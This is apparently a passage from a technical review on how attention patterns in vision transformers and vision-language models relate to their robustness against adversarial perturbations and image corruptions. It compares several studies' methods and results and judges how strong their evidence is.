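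Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, studied such units in ResNets. They scored each unit with

$$SI=\frac{\mu_{max}-\mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max}+\mu_{-max}}$$

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_−max its average for all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 for dogs and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. Leavitt and Morcos then added the network's average score to the training objective, with a positive or negative weight, so that training raised or lowered selectivity.

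The effect of selectivity on robustness depended on how the image was altered. For a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, lowering selectivity raised accuracy from 13.5% to 17% on images with noise, blur and similar corruptions. Under FGSM and PGD attacks, the more selective networks did better once the changes to the image were large enough to outweigh these networks' lower accuracy on clean images. Training on PGD-attacked images also raised selectivity, without any explicit reward for it.

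For single units, sharper tuning was associated with more resistance to attack. However, the PGD test was mild, because at 0.0001 per step it would take 628 steps to cross the budget of 16/255. Leavitt and Morcos tested only convolutional networks and hesitate to generalise further.

### Spreading attention over more tokens

The most direct case against concentrated attention comes from anomaly detection, where a model looks for defects in products or tumours in scans. In *PatchGuard*, Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) define a layer's attention degree as the average number of tokens that each output token draws on. They sorted brain scans into five groups by the attention degree in a ViT's last layer and attacked them with PGD. The higher the degree, the less the attack damaged the model's ability to locate tumours. An adversarially trained model showed the same trend and had higher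 attention degrees overall.

This is only a correlation between images. A scan with a large tumour might draw broad attention and also be harder to attack. Nafez and colleagues therefore changed the attention itself, by adding a penalty during training:

$$R(x)=\frac{1}{\sum_{i,j,k}A_{ijk}\,\mathbb{1}(A_{ijk}\le\delta)}$$

Here A_ijk is the weight that patch j gives to patch k in head i, and δ is 1 divided by the number of patches. The sum includes only weights of δ or less. Training lowers the penalty by raising these small weights, which lowers the large ones because each row adds up to 1.

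The table shows how well the models detected anomalous images at different penalty strengths. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a random anomalous image gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. All the models were trained on attacked images, and the test attack was 1,000-step PGD at 8/255.

| Penalty strength | Industrial parts (MVTec AD), clean | Industrial parts, attacked | Brain scans, clean | Brain scans, attacked |
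|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.3% | 60.7% | 95.2% | 72.0% |
| 1 | 88.1% | 71.1% | 94.3% | 81.0% |
| 2 | 86.2% | 70.1% | 92.8% | 81.2% |
| 5 | 80.1% | 64.1% | 82.5% | 73.2% |

At strength 1, the penalty raised accuracy under attack by nine or ten points and lowered accuracy on clean images by about one point. The industrial-parts model was 70.8% accurate under AutoAttack, almost the same as under PGD, so the result probably doesn't depend on a weak attack. At strength 5, the penalty dominated training and most of the gain disappeared.

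The theory behind the penalty is less convincing than the experiment. Its claim that averaging reduces differences between tokens is sound. Suppose two tokens each give themselves a weight of 0.75 and the other 0.25. To move their outputs by +1 and −1, an attacker has to move the inputs by +2 and −2. If each token attended only to itself, +1 and −1 would be enough. But to move both outputs by +1, the attacker only has to move both inputs by +1 in either case.

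Nafez and colleagues measure the difficulty of an attack by the largest eigenvalue of the attention map's pseudo-inverse (a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix). This eigenvalue is 1 both when each token attends only to itself and when attention is perfectly uniform, so the measure can't distinguish the most concentrated map from the most spread-out one. Their derivation also gives an upper limit on the change an attacker needs, but showing robustness requires a lower limit.

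### Processing fewer tokens

A model can also narrow its focus by skipping most of the image. In *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026) built FDT, a transformer that processes only selected tokens in each layer and passes the rest on unchanged. They trained versions with different target shares of selected tokens on unattacked images from 100 ImageNet classes and compared them with DeiT-S. The average under attack covers 12 attacks and one test with random noise. The momentum attack is a ten-step variant of FGSM with a budget of 8/255.

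| Model | Clean images | Average under attack | Momentum attack alone | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 80.9% | 26.3% | 0.9% | 56.0% |
| FDT, all tokens | 84.5% | 32.5% | 2.5% | 62.9% |
| FDT, 50% target | 81.9% | 33.3% | 3.1% | 57.8% |
| FDT, 20% target | 75.4% | 45.9% | 16.6% | 48.2% |

Selecting fewer tokens raised the average under attack and lowered accuracy on corrupted images. Class-selective units had the same pair of effects in ResNets.

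But the 45.9% figure greatly overstates robustness. Selecting a token is a yes-or-no decision, so gradients don't show an attacker how to change it. Against the 20% version, APGD-CE left 46.7% accuracy, while the momentum attack left 16.6% with the same budget and number of steps. APGD-CE missed successful changes to many images, and an attack designed to manipulate the selection might find more. The result is a reason to doubt that concentration always hurts robustness, but it isn't good evidence that concentration helps.

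### Five kinds of attention in fog

Tamayo-Rousseau, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Attention Matters*, compared five ways of turning scores into attention weights inside a ViT. The one that held up best was doubly stochastic attention, which rescales the map until every row and every column adds up to 1. They first tried random noise, but it hardly separated the five, so they switched to artificial fog. These are the results for models trained on clear images, with the share of clean accuracy that each model kept in brackets:

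| Dataset | Softmax, clear | Softmax, fog | Doubly stochastic, clear | Doubly stochastic, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.6% | 67.0% (75.6%) | 88.0% | 67.2% (76.4%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 65% | 33.5% (51.5%) | 59.2% | 29% (49.0%) |
| Imagenette | 77% | 63% (81.8%) | 75.3% | 63.5% (84.3%) |

The differences are small, and softmax did better on both measures on CIFAR-100. Doubly stochastic attention had a clearer lead when the training images were foggy too. In that case, it kept 99.9% of its clean accuracy on Imagenette, compared with 94.8% for softmax and 96.1% for the next best type.

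Doubly stochastic attention still lets a token focus, so this result doesn't necessarily favour spread-out attention. Every token could put its full weight on a different single token, and all rows and columns would still add up to 1. The constraint limits how much attention any one token can receive, which rules out the arrangement in which all 196 tokens rely on the same one and a change to it grows 14-fold.

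Such a limit might well help against patch attacks, but Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues tested only fog. The ResNet and FDT results show that a design can become more robust to corruption but less robust to attacks, or the reverse.

### Where robust models attend

In adversarially fine-tuned CLIP, the output of the first attention block hardly depends on the image. Nie and colleagues measured this by comparing the block's output for a plain white image with its outputs for 500 random images. The average cosine similarity was 0.37 in standard CLIP and 0.95 in a FARE model, which is adversarially fine-tuned. The measurement involves no attack, so doubts about how Nie and colleagues computed their attacks don't affect it.

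In the first block's attention maps, standard CLIP's class token attended to the outlines and textures of objects, while the FARE model's attended to bright, empty areas, often in the background. Nie and colleagues suggest that small changes have little relative effect on near-white areas.

This is evidence only against focusing on the object. The robust block attends less to the object, but its attention is still highly concentrated, and it falls on something uninformative.

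The pattern is almost the opposite in the last block. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (Croce and Hein, 2022) compared an ordinary DeiT-S with one adversarially trained at 4/255. In the robust model, different heads attended to different parts of the object. The ordinary model's attention maps were "mostly sparse and similar to each other".

In these example images, the ordinary model concentrated on a few tokens, while the robust one covered more of the object, so its attention was apparently both wider and better aimed. The images fit the anomaly-detection results better than one might expect, though they are not measurements.

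Depth may explain why the first and last blocks differ. Early layers process edges and textures, which small perturbations easily disturb, so ignoring these features there could make a model more robust. Later layers have to identify the object. However, the two observations come from different models and training methods, so measuring every layer of a single robust model would be a much better test.

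A model that relies on the object gives an attacker some information about where to attack. When Croce and Hein moved a 16 × 16 adversarial patch around the image, the patch raised the robust models' loss most when it was on class-specific features, such as parts of the object. The best positions against ordinary models formed no such pattern. The robust DeiT-S still kept 21.4% accuracy under their patch attack, while the ordinary one kept 0.0%, so knowing where to attack evidently didn't outweigh the benefit of adversarial training.

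### Guiding CLIP back to the object

If attacks work by drawing attention away from the object, bringing it back should help. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need*, tried this with a method called TGA-ZSR. Their "attention" isn't the softmax map inside a layer. It is the match between each patch's output vector and the text vector for the correct class:

$$A(x)=f_g(x)\cdot g(t)^{\top}$$

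Here f_g(x) contains the patch vectors and g(t) is the text vector. The map was strongest on the object in clean images, but under attack it moved to the background or to another object, or faded. These changes may be more an effect of a successful attack than its cause, because an attack that pushes an image away from its prompt will also disturb a map of how well the patches match that prompt.

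TGA-ZSR fine-tunes CLIP on attacked images with TeCoA's kind of classification loss and two extra terms. One keeps the map for an attacked image close to original CLIP's map for the clean image. The other does the same for clean images, to stop the model from drifting. Yu and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 on Tiny ImageNet with two-step PGD at 1/255, then added the terms one at a time. These are averages over 16 datasets, with 100-step PGD at 1/255 as the attack:

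| Training | Accuracy under PGD | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.90% | 64.42% |
| Classification loss | 29.45% | 44.97% |
| Plus map of attacked image | 31.71% | 49.96% |
| Plus map of clean image | 41.96% | 56.48% |

Realigning the map under attack gained only 2.3 points, while the term computed only on unattacked images gained 10.3, so most of the improvement probably came from staying close to the original CLIP. The choice of map also mattered. When Yu and colleagues replaced the text-guided maps with maps from Grad-CAM, a standard method that doesn't use the text vectors, accuracy under PGD was 29.47%, the same as with the classification loss alone.

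TGA-ZSR's lead over PMG-AFT, an earlier method that also keeps the model's outputs close to original CLIP's, nearly disappears under AutoAttack. Under PGD, TGA-ZSR had 42.1% accuracy and PMG-AFT had 32.5%. Under AutoAttack, they had 30.9% and 30.8%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement against AutoAttack is limited. They also used a much smaller weight for the clean-image term in that test, so they tested a different model, whose clean accuracy could be lower than the 56% in the table.

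So guiding attention towards the object didn't make CLIP easier to attack, which is evidence against the claim that sharper focus generally makes models less robust. It is weak evidence that sharper focus makes them more robust.

### Subtracting attention to function words

Another ICLR 2026 paper, *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Tian, Lin and colleagues, 2025), used subtraction as a defence and reported the opposite of the DiffViT result. The team worked with ALBEF, TCL and BLIP, which have fusion layers where text tokens attend to image tokens. They suspected that words such as "the" and "of" help attackers, because they carry little meaning and so are easy to match with the wrong image.

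Their method, Function-word De-Attention (FDA), works as follows:

1. The fusion layer computes its usual attention from the whole sentence to the image.
2. It computes attention again with every word masked except the function words, which come from a list of 91.
3. It normalises the second set of scores in two ways, once across image tokens and once across text tokens, and multiplies each by the values.
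4. It subtracts each result from the usual output and keeps the smaller of the two differences, value by value.

Tian and colleagues report that FDA cut attack success by an average of 18% on ALBEF, 13% on TCL and 53% on BLIP, compared with the undefended models. Retrieval accuracy fell by less than one point. The attacks tried to match an image with a particular wrong caption, and the attacker had full access to FDA. One version, the masked attack, left function words out of the text to get around the defence. The table shows success rates at 4/255 for text-to-image search on Flickr30k.

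| Model | APGD, undefended | APGD, with FDA | Masked attack, undefended | Masked attack, with FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 16.1% | 13.7% | 80.9% | 75.8% |
| TCL | 81.1% | 58.6% | 81.6% | 86.2% |
| BLIP | 86.4% | 28.4% | 71.3% | 60.6% |

An attacker would choose whichever attack works better. Counting only the more successful attack in each case, FDA lowered the success rate from 86% to 61% on BLIP and from 81% to 76% on ALBEF, but raised it from 82% to 86% on TCL. The BLIP result is a real improvement, but the headline averages overstate the protection.

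The ALBEF row also casts doubt on the explanation that function words are the attacker's easiest route, because leaving them out of the attack raised its success against the undefended model from 16% to 81%. Subtracting attention to adjectives, or to "a", "an" and "the" alone, also lowered attack success on ALBEF, by between 9% and 15%, compared with 23% for function words. Some of the benefit may therefore come from subtraction or further training, regardless of which words are targeted.

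FDA worked best near the start of the fusion layers. Applying it to half the heads in the first fusion layer cut average attack success by 18% on ALBEF and 53% on BLIP, while applying it to the same heads in every layer cut it by only 6% and 26%. On ALBEF, applying it to the other half of the heads in every layer raised attack success by 9%.

Untargeted attacks are closer to those used on DiffCLIP. Tian and colleagues tested FDA against untargeted attacks only in combination with TeCoA or FARE, and the gains were small. In retrieval, adding FDA increased the relative reduction in attack success by 0.4 to 4 percentage points.

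Subtraction might help FDA, even though it seems to hurt DiffCLIP, because FDA's two maps may respond more alike to an attack. Unlike differential attention, FDA uses the same query and key matrices for both maps, and the attacker can't alter the text that supplies the queries. If the maps do respond more alike, subtraction would cancel part of the disturbance, as Takahashi and colleagues' formula predicts for aligned gradients. This is a guess, because nobody seems to have measured gradient alignment in FDA. Tian and colleagues left out CLIP because it has no fusion layers.

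### Where the results still conflict

Studies disagree on whether focusing attention on fewer tokens reduces robustness. PatchGuard's penalty improved robustness by spreading attention out, while FDT seemed to improve it by dropping tokens. PatchGuard has the stronger evidence, because its results were nearly the same under PGD and AutoAttack. But its models detect anomalies, and the penalty spread attention only in the last layer.

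Softmax is least sensitive to changes in its inputs when attention is either nearly uniform or almost entirely on one token, so it doesn't favour spreading attention over focusing it. On CIFAR-100, Yudin and colleagues' models did slightly better against AutoAttack when the training penalty allowed both extremes than when it rewarded only spreading.

It is also unclear how widely attention can spread and still stay on the object. An attention map that covers a whole dog is wider than one that covers three patches, but making it more uniform than that moves weight from the dog to the background. PatchGuard's losses at the highest penalty strength could reflect this or unstable training. Measuring the attention degree and the share of attention on the object in the same models, before and after adversarial training, would help separate the spread of attention from its focus on the object.

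DiffViT may not be evidence that sharper focus reduces robustness. Attacks on it became less successful when λ started above 0.8, even though the model was then subtracting more. Kong and colleagues also found that differential attention in a language model was often no more concentrated than ordinary attention. If that is also true of DiffViT, its weakness comes from subtracting two separately learned maps and has little to do with sharper focus.
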